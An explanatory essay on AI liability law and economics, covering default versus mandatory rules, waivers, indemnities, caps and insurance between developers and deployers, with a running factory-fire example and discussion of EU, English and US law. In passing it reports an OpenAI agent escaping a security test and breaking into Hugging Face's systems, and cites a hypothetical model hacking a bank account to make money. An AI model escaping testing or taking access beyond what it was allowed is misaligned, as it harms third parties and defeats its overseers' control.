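# Mandatory and default liability rules for AI: when the law should stop parties from reallocating risk by contract

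## Who pays for harm caused by AI, and what a contract can change

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures a person or damages property, several firms may have contributed, such as the one that trained the underlying model, the one that built a product on it, and the one that bought and used the product. Liability rules determine which of these firms the injured person can sue and what that person must prove. But the firms can often use contracts with one another to shift the cost away from the firm that a court would order to pay.

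Lawyers distinguish default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise, from mandatory rules, which no agreement can change. The dispute over AI is which liability rules should be mandatory. Supporters of default rules usually start from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that parties who can bargain easily will move a risk to whoever handles it best. Some AI bills, however, would void contract terms that shift liability.

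Few of these questions have reached a court. In England the main guide is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026), a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group with government backing. It does not bind judges, but the law firm Mills & Reeve predicts in *FutureProof* (2026) that it will influence them. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on defective products, applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. In the United States each state has its own law on the subject, and advisers to the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* were still meeting to discuss a draft in June 2026.

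### The parties and a running example

The developer is the firm that trains an AI model and supplies it to others. The deployer uses the model in its own product, service or operations, as a hospital does when it reads scans with an AI tool. A user is a person or business that uses the deployer's product, normally after accepting its terms. A bystander is someone harmed by the system who has no contract with the developer or the deployer. A hypothetical example from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) is the holder of a bank account that a model hacks into after a user tells it to make money.

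Real supply chains are longer. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, lists data providers and hosting suppliers among the participants the Taskforce considered. A developer can also be the deployer, if it sells its own chatbot to the public. And harm can occur during testing, before there is any deployer or user. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a debate that now includes such harm. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* recounts a case in which an OpenAI agent escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

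A hypothetical case makes the rules easier to compare. A deployer builds an AI agent on a developer's model and sells it to factory owners, who let it run their heating and ventilation. Each year there is a 5% chance that a bad command from the agent will start a fire that does $100 million of damage to a neighbour's property. The neighbour is a bystander, and the factory owner, who followed every instruction, is not at fault. The developer could cut the chance of a fire to 1% by spending $2 million a year on more thorough testing of the model.

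Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability:

- without the testing, 5% of $100 million, or $5 million a year;
- with the testing, 1% of $100 million, or $1 million a year.

The testing therefore costs $2 million a year and prevents $4 million in expected harm, a net gain of $2 million a year for society as a whole. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Tort and contract

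The neighbour's claim must be in tort, the body of law that makes people liable for harm whether or not they promised anything. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe its central rule as a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. A firm owes that duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty exists without a contract, though a contract can sometimes limit it.

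Contract is the other source of liability, and it binds only those who agree to it. If the developer promised that its model would pass certain safety tests and the model did not, the deployer can sue for breach of contract, but the neighbour ordinarily cannot because they are not a party to it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a summary of the Taskforce's statement, reports that the Taskforce expects contract to be the main way in which firms in the AI supply chain divide liability, with negligence applying where there is no contract.

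Negligence is the usual standard in tort, under which a defendant pays only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024), the injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm that courts recognise. Reasonable care is the care a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same position. A developer could not excuse itself by pleading ignorance of a common technique, and even following industry standards may not be enough if the whole industry is lax.

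Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took due care. Traditional examples in American law are keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas.

Suppose the developer in the running example pays for the testing and the fire breaks out anyway. It probably owes the neighbour nothing under negligence, because it took reasonable care, but it owes $100 million under strict liability. If it had skipped the testing, it would probably be liable under either standard, because the testing costs $2 million and would have avoided $4 million of expected harm, although a court doesn't have to decide negligence by comparing those figures.

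The law is less certain about which firms owe a duty of care. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. The maker of a narrow tool, such as software for reading scans, is more likely to owe one. Van der Merwe and colleagues, writing about American law, find it plausible that a careless developer would be liable even if a user or a criminal triggered the harm, but they expect state courts to differ.

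Strict liability for defective products also varies from place to place. The European directive counts software as a product. Mills & Reeve explain that the equivalent British statute covers only tangible goods, so it applies to the AI inside a robot but probably not to a chatbot.

Tort law also does less for people who have lost only money. Courts award damages for wages lost because of a broken leg, but Choi notes that they often dismiss claims for lost profits or goodwill where nobody suffered physical harm, reasoning that the parties should have dealt with such risks by contract. This matters a good deal for AI agents that handle payments. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports an October 2026 warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase that customers who give their login details to an agent will bear the resulting losses.

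### Default and mandatory rules

Ungerer's *Default Rules* defines defaults as legal norms that apply unless the parties contract around them. For example, the law may require the seller of a used car to disclose certain faults, but the buyer can agree to take the car "as is". A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2024) cites such clauses as a common way to opt out of disclosure duties. Most of the rules on how parties must perform a contract, and what they owe for breaking it, are defaults.

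The minimum wage is a mandatory rule. A worker who willingly signs a contract for less can still claim the full minimum. *A Theory of Mandatory Rules*, an article in the Texas Law Review, lists minimum-wage statutes alongside usury laws, which limit the interest a lender may charge, and laws that set a minimum liability for builders whose work is defective.

The same article notes that mandatory rules differ in how much room they leave. Some permit departures in one direction only, as the minimum wage permits higher pay. Others give way if the parties meet certain conditions. English law on contracts between businesses has a rule of the second kind. AI suppliers commonly write that they do not guarantee accurate output and that the customer alone must verify it. EM Law (2026) explains that such disclaimers can limit the supplier's liability, or stop the customer from suing over a known risk,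 but only if they pass the reasonableness test under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977.

### Waivers, caps, indemnities and insurance

The year of the fire shows how each of these affects a claim. Suppose both firms are liable to the neighbour, who collects the whole $100 million from the deployer, and a court would split the cost equally between the firms. The deployer can then recover $50 million from the developer through what lawyers call a right of contribution or recourse.

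A waiver is a term by which one party gives up a claim in advance. If the deployer has waived recourse against the developer, it loses its $50 million claim. A liability cap preserves the claim but limits the amount recoverable, so under a $10 million cap the deployer recovers $10 million. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse another party for what that party must pay someone else. With a full indemnity from the developer, the deployer recovers all $100 million, which is more than the court would have awarded it.

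Insurance leaves the two firms' claims against each other unchanged and adds another payer. In return for a premium, the insurer covers what the policyholder owes, up to the policy limit.

| Terms in force | Developer bears | Deployer bears | Insurer bears | Neighbour receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50m | $50m | – | $100m |
| Deployer waives recourse | $0 | $100m | – | $100m |
| $10m cap on recourse | $10m | $90m | – | $100m |
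| Full indemnity from developer | $100m | $0 | – | $100m |
| Deployer waives recourse and holds a $60m policy | $0 | $40m | $60m | $100m |

The deployer may also indemnify the developer, promising to reimburse it if the neighbour sues the developer first. Either promise is worth only as much as the firm making it can pay, so Farrer & Co's *Liability for AI in the supply chain* suggests that a customer relying on an AI provider's indemnity find out whether the provider has insurance.

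Shoosmiths' *New tech old law* reports that AI vendors have been reluctant to offer detailed cover for what happens when others use their products, although larger vendors increasingly give indemnities against intellectual property claims over AI output. A firm between the developer and the end customer may therefore owe its own customers more than it can recover from the developer. A&O Shearman call this position the "squeezed middle".

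It is harder to tell how much of the risk insurers carry. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues could not determine from public information whether the leading AI developers had liability insurance for such harm, or how much. They add that insurers typically cap payouts.

### Liability to the injured and allocation between the firms

The neighbour receives $100 million in every row of the table, provided that the firms and the insurer can pay. The contract between the developer and the deployer affects only what they owe each other. A legislature can therefore set mandatory rules on what an injured person can claim, and from whom, while letting the firms divide the cost by contract.

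The European Union's directive does roughly this. A firm that sells an AI agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer, and a developer whose defective model is a component of that agent can also be liable. If both are liable, the injured person may recover the full amount from either. Under Article 15, no contract term can limit or exclude their liability to the injured person. This protects users as much as bystanders, so a user who clicked through a disclaimer can still bring a claim.

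Article 14 gives a firm that has paid compensation a right to seek recourse from the other liable firms under national law. The directive expressly recognises one waiver of that right. A manufacturer that builds a software component into its product can agree by contract to give up recourse against the component's maker if the component is defective, provided the maker was a small firm when it put the component on the market. The waiver does not affect the injured person's claim.

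The mandatory part protects only natural persons. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not damage to property used only for professional purposes or loss of professional data. In the running example, the directive would apply if the fire burned down the neighbour's house, but a company whose factory next door burned down would have to rely on other national law.

English law reaches a similar division through the courts. The Taskforce considered a case in which a National Health Service trust, the public body that runs a hospital, uses a faulty AI diagnostic tool that harms a patient. As Mills & Reeve report, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because it cannot delegate its duty to protect patients. It may be liable even if it took all reasonable steps itself. After paying the patient, the trust can seek a contribution from the developer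 under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. A liability cap in the supply contract could reduce what the trust gets back, but the patient never agreed to the cap and can still claim in full from the trust.

A law that makes developers liable to injured people may still let them shift the cost to others by contract. Suppose a statute entitles an injured neighbour to $100 million from the developer and forbids any contract term that reduces the claim. If the deployer had earlier agreed to indemnify the developer, the developer pays the neighbour and then recovers the $100 million from the deployer. A legislature that wanted the developer to bear the loss would also need a mandatory rule voiding the indemnity.

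## The case for letting businesses allocate AI risk themselves

A legislature might have good reason to leave that indemnity alone. If the developer and the deployer both know the risk and can bargain cheaply, the testing will happen whichever of them has to pay for a fire. A law that voids their agreement would then raise their costs without making anyone safer. This argument goes back to Ronald Coase's 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost", which used the example of stray cattle damaging a neighbor's crops.

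### Coase's cattle

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, disputed the view of most economists of the time that a factory whose smoke harmed its neighbours should pay for the damage, pay a tax or move elsewhere. He used the example of a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a farmer's land and destroy crops that sell for $1 a ton. Two steers destroy three tons a year, three destroy six and four destroy ten, so the third steer adds $3 of damage a year.

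If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, keeping the third steer means paying the farmer another $3. If it does not, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the steer removed, and the cattle-raiser gives up that money by keeping it. The third steer costs its owner $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size, and the legal rule changes only how much money each of them ends up with.

Sometimes the victim can prevent the harm more cheaply than the party causing it. Suppose the farmer makes $2 a year from a strip of land on which the cattle do $3 of damage. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he would pay anything under $3 to have the strip left unplanted, and the farmer would accept anything over $2. Coase concluded that such harm is reciprocal, because protecting the farmer hurts the cattle-raiser, and that the useful question is which harm is more serious.

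All this assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms on offer, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If those steps cost more than the parties would gain from the deal, they won't make it, and the risk stays where the law first put it.

Medema (2020) separates the Coase theorem into two claims. The first is that rational parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the legal rights initially, provided transactions are free. The second is that the outcome will also be the same whoever starts with the rights, but only if, roughly, wealth does not alter how much people value what is at stake and everyone has the money to back up that value. A deployer with $1 million, for example, can't offer $4 million for testing, even if it wants to.

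### The bargain over testing

Now take a deployer that could pay $100 million and knows the odds of a fire. Assume the neighbour can collect in full from either firm, whether or not the firms took care, and that the contract decides which firm finally bears the loss.

If the developer bears the cost of fires, it will run the tests. Skipping them would cost it an expected $5 million a year, while testing would cost $3 million ($2 million for the tests and $1 million for the fires that still happen).

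If the deployer bears the loss, the tests reduce its expected bill from $5 million to $1 million, so it would pay up to $4 million for them. The developer would run them for anything above $2 million. At a price of $3 million, each firm is $1 million a year better off than without testing.

That bargain works only if the deployer can check that the developer ran the tests. Otherwise the developer could take the $3 million and skip them. A deployer that expects this won't pay, and the model will go untested.

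The firms can solve the problem by leaving the loss with the developer, which then has a financial reason to test. The deployer saves $5 million a year and the developer takes on $3 million in costs, compared with an untested model whose fires the deployer pays for. If the price of the model rises by $4 million, each firm gains $1 million.

| Who bears the loss | Can the deployer check the testing? | Does the developer test? | Combined yearly cost |
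|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes or no | Yes | $3m |
| Deployer | Yes | Yes | $3m |
| Deployer | No | No | $5m |

So informed firms will avoid the bottom row without legislation. If two such firms agree that the deployer should bear the loss, it is probably because the deployer can check the developer's work, or because the deployer's precautions matter more than the developer's.

### When liability makes no difference to safety

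Economists who study product safety have a formal version of this result. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, a survey of the field, cites Hamada (1976) for it. In the model, what matters to an informed buyer is the full price of a product:

P = p + s + r(s)L

Here p is the cost of making the product, s is spending on safety, r(s) is the chance of an injury given that spending, and L is the loss if one occurs. If the buyer bears the loss, the seller charges p + s and the buyer adds the expected harm, r(s)L, when judging what the product will cost. If the seller bears the loss, it includes r(s)L in the price. In both cases the full cost to the buyer is P = p + s + r(s)L. The seller wins customers by making P as low as possible, so it spends on safety until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm.

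In the running example, the full price is p + $5 million without the tests and p + $3 million with them, so an untested model costs the buyer more under either rule. The economic model covers injuries to the buyer, but the arithmetic is the same for the neighbour's fire as long as the neighbour can collect in full from the deployer.

Even a developer with little competition has a reason to test its model if its customers are informed. Skipping the tests would save it $2 million but reduce what an informed deployer will pay by $4 million. Geistfeld reports that a monopolist facing perfectly informed buyers makes more money by selling a safe product at an inflated price. The result is less certain when the cost of safety per customer depends on how much the firm sells. This is often true of AI testing, because a developer can test a model once and sell it to thousands of deployers. Geistfeld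 calls it a difficult empirical question whether sellers with market power provide too little safety.

The argument also makes the strong assumptions that buyers are all alike, know the risk, and do nothing that affects it. Buyers who underestimate the risk will demand too little safety.

Insurance can undo this result even when buyers know the risk perfectly. If an insurer charges the same premium whatever product its customer uses, the customer has less reason to pay for a safer one. Suppose the deployer has a $60 million policy with such a premium. It then bears only $40 million of each fire, so cutting the risk by four percentage points saves it $1.6 million a year, and it won't buy the tests, which cost $2 million. If the insurer lowered the premium to match the lower risk, the deployer would save another $2.4 million, and the tests would be worth buying again. According to Geistfeld,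 liability insurers in the 1970s rarely set premiums by the riskiness of a manufacturer's products, but they commonly did later. The case for free bargaining over AI therefore depends partly on whether insurers can tell a tested model from an untested one.

### Enforcing deals between firms

Schwartz and Scott (2003) argue in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* that when both parties are firms, contract law should help them maximise their joint gains and do nothing else. In the running example, the joint gain from testing is $2 million a year. Because the firms keep that gain, they have a better reason than any judge to find the terms that produce it.

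Schwartz and Scott answer the objection that the law should be fair to the weaker firm. They argue that trying to make it fair is usually futile, because firms will contract out of a fair rule that reduces their joint gains. If the rule is mandatory, firms can still offset much of its effect by adjusting the price. A developer that must bear the $3 million cost of testing and remaining fires will try to add $3 million to its bill.

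Their theory covers only corporations with at least five employees, limited partnerships, and professional partnerships such as law firms. It excludes businesses like a gift shop run by a retired teacher, because the owner has much in common with an ordinary consumer. Many businesses that use AI are that small.

Schwartz and Scott also set aside harm to outsiders, which they leave to environmental and antitrust law. They accept mandatory rules that prevent such harm or that address market failures disclosure cannot cure. As an example of the second kind, they give the ban on disclaimers for defective consumer products, since a label is a poor way to tell shoppers the odds of a defect. Their theory therefore supports an indemnity between developer and deployer only if some other law makes the firms liable for harm to outsiders.

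American courts already leave many losses between businesses to contract. The best-known example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.* (1986). Delaval made $1.4 million turbines for four oil tankers worth $125 million each. A ring inside one turbine disintegrated, leaving the ship short of power in a storm. On another ship, a valve had been installed backwards. The companies that chartered the ships had agreed to take them "as is" and to pay for repairs, but they sued Delaval in tort for more than $8 million in repair costs and lost income.

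The court ruled unanimously against the charterers. It held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in tort to prevent a product from injuring itself. Businesses can insure against such losses, and a buyer that accepts a limited warranty pays less in exchange. The court added that commercial dealings generally don't involve large differences in bargaining power. It also worried about where tort claims would stop, since the charterers' customers, and those customers' own customers, might sue over the same delays.

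Lawyers call this the economic loss rule. The court was applying maritime law, but it followed the approach that most American courts already took in non-maritime cases. In 2013 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, extended the rule to a firm that had modified a ship. By analogy, a business that pays a developer to adapt a model might have to rely on its contract if the adapted model simply doesn't work.

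The rule in *East River* does not extend to injured people or to property other than the product. If an AI agent broke down, stopping a factory's production for a week and starting a fire that harmed a neighbour, the rule would limit the factory owner to its remedies under the contract for the lost production, but it would not stop the neighbour from suing over the fire.

### Default rules that firms can change

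Contracts often fail to mention a risk, and courts then need a default rule to fill the gap. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner distinguished two ways to choose that rule.

A majoritarian default is the rule most parties would have agreed to, so they don't have to write it into their contracts. If most deployers can't check a developer's testing, informed developers and deployers would usually agree to leave the loss with the developer, and the default would leave it there too. A deployer with better safeguards could still agree to take on the risk in exchange for a lower price.

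Boardman (2013) explains in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* that a penalty default fills a gap in a contract with a term that at least one party dislikes, so that this party has to reveal information to escape it. For example, a legislature could make developers bear the whole loss from a fire unless the contract moves it to the deployer and sets out the model's test results. A developer with good results would disclose them and negotiate, while one that preferred to say nothing would keep the loss. Boardman notes that leading scholars disagree about which existing rules, if any, work this way, so there is little settled experience to draw on.

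Schwartz and Scott doubt that legislatures can write good defaults for firms, because one rule has to suit many kinds of deals. American sales law, for instance, lets a business buyer recover losses that the seller had reason to foresee, such as lost profits. Firms routinely contract out of this rule, and the seller promises to repair or replace faulty goods instead. Contracting out is also risky, because courts tend to presume that a default is fair and may read an exception to it narrowly.

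A bad default rule does limited damage because two firms that dislike it can replace it by contract for the price of their lawyers' fees. If a mandatory rule doesn't suit them, they can't contract around it and may lose the whole gain from the arrangement they would have preferred.

### What a mandatory rule costs

Suppose the deployer could install a temperature cut-off that overrides the agent. The cut-off costs $500,000 a year, reduces the risk of fire to 1%, and makes the developer's tests unnecessary. The cheapest arrangement is now for the deployer to install the cut-off and bear the loss, at a combined cost of $1.5 million a year.

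If the law makes the developer pay for every fire and voids any indemnity, the deployer no longer has a financial reason to install the device. The developer could pay for the device, but it may not be able to tell whether the deployer keeps it switched on. If it can't, it will run its own tests instead. The combined cost will then be $3 million, and the mandatory rule will have wasted $1.5 million a year without preventing any fires.

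Schwartz and Scott give an example in which a mandatory rule stops an investment. A seller can spend $12 to give a product an 80% chance of being worth $40 to the buyer. Without the investment, the product will certainly be worth $20. The buyer can't see whether the seller made the investment, and neither side could prove the product's value in court.

A contract can still work if the seller pays the buyer $12 at the start and may later demand a price equal to whatever the product turns out to be worth. Because the seller collects the full value, it makes the investment, and each side expects to gain $12. But the contract is vulnerable if the product turns out to be worth $40, because the buyer can then return the $12, refuse the price and bargain it down to $20.

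A clause forbidding renegotiation would prevent this, but American courts won't enforce one. The seller foresees the renegotiation and doesn't invest, so the two sides split the $20 value of the basic product, $10 each. The mandatory rule costs them $4 in total. The example matters for AI because it concerns quality that a buyer can't check. It suggests that firms sometimes solve that problem with terms that look pointless or unfair to outsiders.

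A mandatory rule also applies the same terms to very different customers. Suppose a developer sells an agent to ten businesses. Nine are shops that use it to handle stock, and it is likely to cause each of them $100,000 of harm a year. The tenth uses it to control factory heating, where it is likely to cause $1 million of harm a year. If the developer must bear all the losses and charges everyone the same, each customer pays $190,000 a year for the risk. Each shop pays $90,000 too much, and the factory business pays $810,000 too little. Some shops may stop using the product as a result.

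Geistfeld traces this argument to Oi (1973), who wanted sellers to be free of liability so that low-risk buyers could choose a cheaper product. The argument is weaker when a developer can see how its customers use the model, because the developer can then charge the factory business more, even under a mandatory rule, which shrinks the subsidy.

Freedom of contract also has problems when customers differ in risk. Ordover (1979), whose reply Geistfeld also reports, showed that low-risk buyers must accept incomplete cover to set themselves apart from high-risk ones, and that the losses from this may exceed the gains. Hua and Spier (2020), in *Product safety, contracts, and liability*, model a firm whose customers differ in how often they have accidents. The firm accepts liability and invests efficiently in safety if the accident-prone customers get the least net benefit from the product, but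 disclaims liability and invests too little if they get the most.

A plausible reason is that a firm sets its price to keep its least eager customer. When that customer is also the safest, extra safety barely raises the price the firm can charge, even though other customers need it badly. This may often be true of AI, since a hospital could gain far more from a model than a florist could, and also lose far more when it fails. Hua and Spier conclude that limits on waivers are needed to make such products safer. Their argument seriously qualifies the Coasean case because it doesn't assume that anyone is ignorant or that outsiders are harmed.

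The cost of compensation is another argument for waivers. Geistfeld, drawing on Epstein (1985) and Priest (1987), explains that people can often insure themselves against an injury more cheaply than a seller can insure them. A person's own insurer requires only proof of the loss, whereas a seller's insurer also requires proof that the product caused it, which may take a lawsuit.

This need not outweigh safety. Suppose the fire would burn the deployer's own building, the deployer can't check the testing, and legal costs raise the developer's bill for a $100 million claim to $150 million. Developer liability then costs $3.5 million a year: $2 million for tests and 1% of $150 million. A waiver leaves the model untested and costs $5 million. The two arrangements would cost the same only if claims cost three times the loss itself. Where testing does less to reduce the risk, a waiver becomes attractive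 at a much lower cost per claim.

Liability can also keep products off the market. Geistfeld considers a 1987 survey probably the most reliable of its kind. In it, the consultancy Egon Zehnder International questioned 101 senior executives at the largest listed American companies. Because of product liability, about 20% of the companies had decided against introducing new products, and more than half had added safety features. The survey covered liability in general, so it can't show how much of either effect would disappear if firms could contract out of it.

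### AI agents as negotiators

Standard terms are common partly because tailored ones take time and lawyers to negotiate. In a 2025 essay on Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball suggests that AI systems acting for each side could negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent. Other AI systems, working as actuaries and economists, would estimate the risks. The developer might offer a florist millions of dollars in coverage beyond the florist's own insurance, much as cloud computing companies already indemnify low-risk uses of their services. A hospital would get less generous terms.

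Developers would be shielded from tort claims in return for taking part. Ball would let legislatures set minimum terms for the contracts, as they do for insurance, and would require developers to publish basic information about how they trained and evaluated their models. He presents the scheme as one idea among many and excludes catastrophes, such as an accidental pandemic, because he thinks it would not be enough for them.

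If the shield protected only the developer, the neighbour in the running example could still sue the deployer, and a solvent deployer would still pay up to $4 million for testing. If it protected both firms, a fire would cost them nothing, and neither would spend $2 million to prevent one. Ball says that the contracts could include compensation for third parties. But firms that owe the neighbour nothing have little reason to include it, so the legislature would have to require it, and the scheme would then rest on a mandatory rule.

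The benefit of cheaper negotiation depends on the size of the deal. In the running example, testing produces a net gain of $2 million a year. If lawyers charged $50,000 to negotiate the contract, the firms would hire them and go ahead with the testing. An AI negotiator would save the firms that fee but would not change the level of safety.

Small customers could benefit more. A florist won't pay a lawyer $5,000 to negotiate tailored terms worth $500 a year, so it accepts the standard form. If an AI agent could negotiate for a few dollars, the florist could waive cover it doesn't need and stop subsidising riskier customers. A capable agent might also give a very small business some of the competence that Schwartz and Scott expect only of larger firms. But the florist's agent might run on the developer's own model, in which case it might favour the developer.

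AI agents seem best suited to reducing two of the costs on Coase's list, those of negotiating and drafting. Checking that the other side has kept its word is harder. An agent can read test reports faster than a lawyer can, but only if the developer hands them over, and it can't easily tell whether the developer left out the bad ones. Schwartz and Scott point out that missing information can prevent firms from writing certain contracts even when contracting costs nothing. A deployer that can't verify the testing faces this problem however little it costs its agent to negotiate, and its best course is still to leave the loss with the developer. Ball's disclosure requirement would ease the problem if developers could not contract out of it.

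## Bargains in which one side does not know the risk

A default rule that leaves the loss with the developer protects a deployer only if the deployer sees a reason to keep it. Suppose the deployer in the running example thinks the untested agent has a 1% chance of starting a fire each year, when the real chance is 5%. The deployer has enough money to compensate the neighbour in full. Under the default rule, the developer bears the loss, so it runs the tests, and the tests and remaining fires cost it $3 million a year.

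The developer then offers to cut the price by $1.5 million a year in return for a waiver. The deployer expects fires to cost it $1 million, so it signs, thinking it will gain $500,000. The developer no longer pays for fires, so it drops the tests.

| | Yearly cost before the waiver | Yearly cost after it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $3m | $1.5m | Gains $1.5m |
| Deployer, by its own estimate | $0 | –$0.5m | Expects to gain $0.5m |
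| Deployer, in fact | $0 | $3.5m | Loses $3.5m |
| Both firms together | $3m | $5m | Lose $2m |

A smaller error would have caused the same harm. The waiver saves the developer $3 million a year, so it can offer a discount of up to that amount, and the deployer will accept if the discount exceeds the loss it expects. A deployer that estimates the risk at 2.9% could still accept.

This deployer would not buy the tests separately either. If it thinks they would cut the risk from 1% to 0.2%, it will pay at most $800,000 for them, but they cost $2 million.

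Deployers are slow to correct the mistake through experience. With a 5% yearly risk, a deployer has a 77% chance of going five years without a fire, so it learns very little from having avoided one. A developer with 1,000 such customers would see about 50 fires a year and know the true rate almost at once. A rival developer could warn the deployer, but the warning might discourage it from using AI agents at all, and every other careful developer would benefit from the warning without paying for it.

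### When buyers misjudge the risk

*Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010), a survey of the theory, reports a 1977 result by the economist Michael Spence. If buyers over- or underestimate safety, sellers in a competitive market who bear no liability won't take the right amount of care, but sellers under strict liability will.

The full-price formula from the previous section shows why. Suppose buyers estimate the risk at k times its true level. The full price they see is then:

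p + s + k × r(s)L

The seller now stops spending on safety once the last dollar prevents 1/k dollars of harm, instead of one dollar. If buyers think the risk is a fifth of its actual size, k is 0.2, and the seller stops when another dollar would still prevent about $5 of harm. If they think it is five times its actual size, the seller keeps spending until a dollar prevents only 20 cents of harm. Under strict liability the seller pays r(s)L itself, so its spending on safety doesn't depend on k.

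The effect of a buyer's mistake depends on what the buyer misjudges. A buyer who misjudges how dangerous a model is, but knows exactly how much each safety measure reduces the danger, will pay the right amount for safety but may buy the model when it shouldn't. The result also assumes that the seller knows the true risk, and the developer of a new model may misjudge it too. Strict liability then replaces the buyer's error with the developer's, which is still an improvement if the developer has better data.

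*Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (Polinsky and Rogerson, 1983) found that negligence is a better rule than strict liability when buyers underestimate losses and the seller has enough market power. Strict liability still produces the right level of safety, but a seller with market power sells too little. Under negligence, a careful seller doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. Buyers underestimate the cost of those accidents and buy more, which partly offsets the effect of the seller's high price.

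Only a few companies make frontier models, so the finding may well apply to them. But it favours one kind of liability over another and does not support waivers. A deployer that underestimates the risk will also sell its negligence claim for too little.

### Buyers who know that they don't know

Even a perfectly rational buyer may be unable to see how much care the seller takes. The previous section's solution was a contract that leaves the loss with the developer.

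Daughety and Reinganum point out that the parties can renegotiate such a contract, and they credit Arlen and MacLeod (2003) with making the same point about medical malpractice. Suppose the two firms would spend $40 million in legal fees on each fire, arguing over who pays. Once the model has passed its tests, the risk is 1%, and a waiver would save them $400,000 a year in expected fees. The deployer therefore has a reason to offer a waiver in exchange for a discount of a little over $1 million.

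But a developer that expects this offer has no reason to run the tests, because it won't pay for the fires and the deployer can't see whether it ran them. In a formal version of the argument, Wickelgren (2005) found a second possible outcome, in which the seller invests in safety only some of the time.

A ban on waivers solves the problem by making the developer's promise irrevocable. The firms can't easily do this by contract, because American courts won't enforce a clause that forbids renegotiation. The ban's value depends on the legal costs, since without them the deployer has no reason to offer a waiver.

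Contract terms can also do harm through what they reveal about the party offering them. Spence suggested that a seller could show that its product is good by offering to accept liability. *Legal Restrictions on Private Contracts Can Enhance Efficiency* (Aghion and Hermalin, 1990) showed that such signals can leave both good and bad parties worse off.

In the main example, an entrepreneur knows whether her project is likely to succeed, but the investor does not. If her project is good, she can show this by promising him a large payment if it fails, even if that means losing her house. She might prefer to make no promise and let him think the project is average. But when other entrepreneurs are making the promise, he takes her silence as a sign that her project is bad.

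If the law forbids the promise, the investor can no longer infer anything from an entrepreneur's failure to make it. The investor treats every project as average, so entrepreneurs with bad projects get better terms and those with good projects no longer risk their houses. This can help both groups if the good entrepreneurs gain more from the lower risk than they lose by being treated as average.

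The same reasoning can justify a minimum instead of a maximum. Aghion and Hermalin consider an employee who knows how likely she is to become pregnant. She may ask for no maternity leave to look like a worker who won't need it. Other employees copy her, and contracts end up with too little leave. A law that requires leave can then make employees better off on average.

The theory therefore supports different rules for AI developers and deployers. A developer with a safe model might promise an excessive indemnity to prove that the model is safe, so a legal limit on indemnities would be useful. It would also be useful to forbid deployers from waiving protection, since one with good safeguards might do so to prove that it is a low-risk customer.

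The second case fits the AI market poorly. In Aghion and Hermalin's model, the informed side has the bargaining power and proposes the terms. If the uninformed side proposes them, restrictions can't help, because that side already bears the cost of getting the informed side to reveal what it knows. Developers usually write AI contracts, and a deployer with inside knowledge of its own safeguards usually has to take what they offer. The first case would require developers of safe models to compete to accept more liability, and their standard terms suggest that they don't.

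Choi and Spier (2010) studied a market closer to this one, in which competing sellers write the terms and customers know their own risk. As Daughety and Reinganum describe it, sellers attract low-risk customers by offering a lower price and only partial compensation. Because the sellers bear only part of the harm, they take too little care. Making full compensation mandatory corrects this, unless the market contains too many high-risk customers who would be better off without the product.

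Aghion and Hermalin admit that studying one relationship at a time "makes too strong a case for restrictions". A restriction that suits a large company may hurt a corner shop, and their model leaves out the danger that protected parties become careless. They show that a ban can help well-informed, rational people, but testing whether a particular ban does so would require data that nobody has for AI contracts.

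### What the law already does for consumers

American courts reached a similar conclusion about consumers in a different way. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth, made by Chrysler. Ten days after delivery, the steering failed while his wife, Helen, was driving on a smooth road, and she was injured. The printed warranty promised only to replace defective parts at the factory and excluded every other warranty.

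The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce that limit. The manufacturers' trade association had written the form, and the three largest manufacturers, which made 93.5% of the passenger cars produced in 1958, all used it. A buyer who disliked the warranty therefore had little chance of finding a different one. The court also thought an ordinary person who read about replacement parts would not realise that he was giving up a claim for injury.

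The judges also argued that manufacturers had less reason to be careful about safety because they all offered the same warranty, so none could win customers by offering a better one. Spence's analysis suggests that even fierce competition might not have solved the problem if buyers had underestimated the risk.

The American Law Institute later adopted a general rule in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that courts often follow. Under section 18, disclaimers and waivers do not block or reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for harm to people from a new product. In an official comment, the Institute presumed that ordinary consumers lack the information and bargaining power to make a fair agreement limiting such claims. It left open whether consumers with full information and powerful representatives could make a fair agreement.

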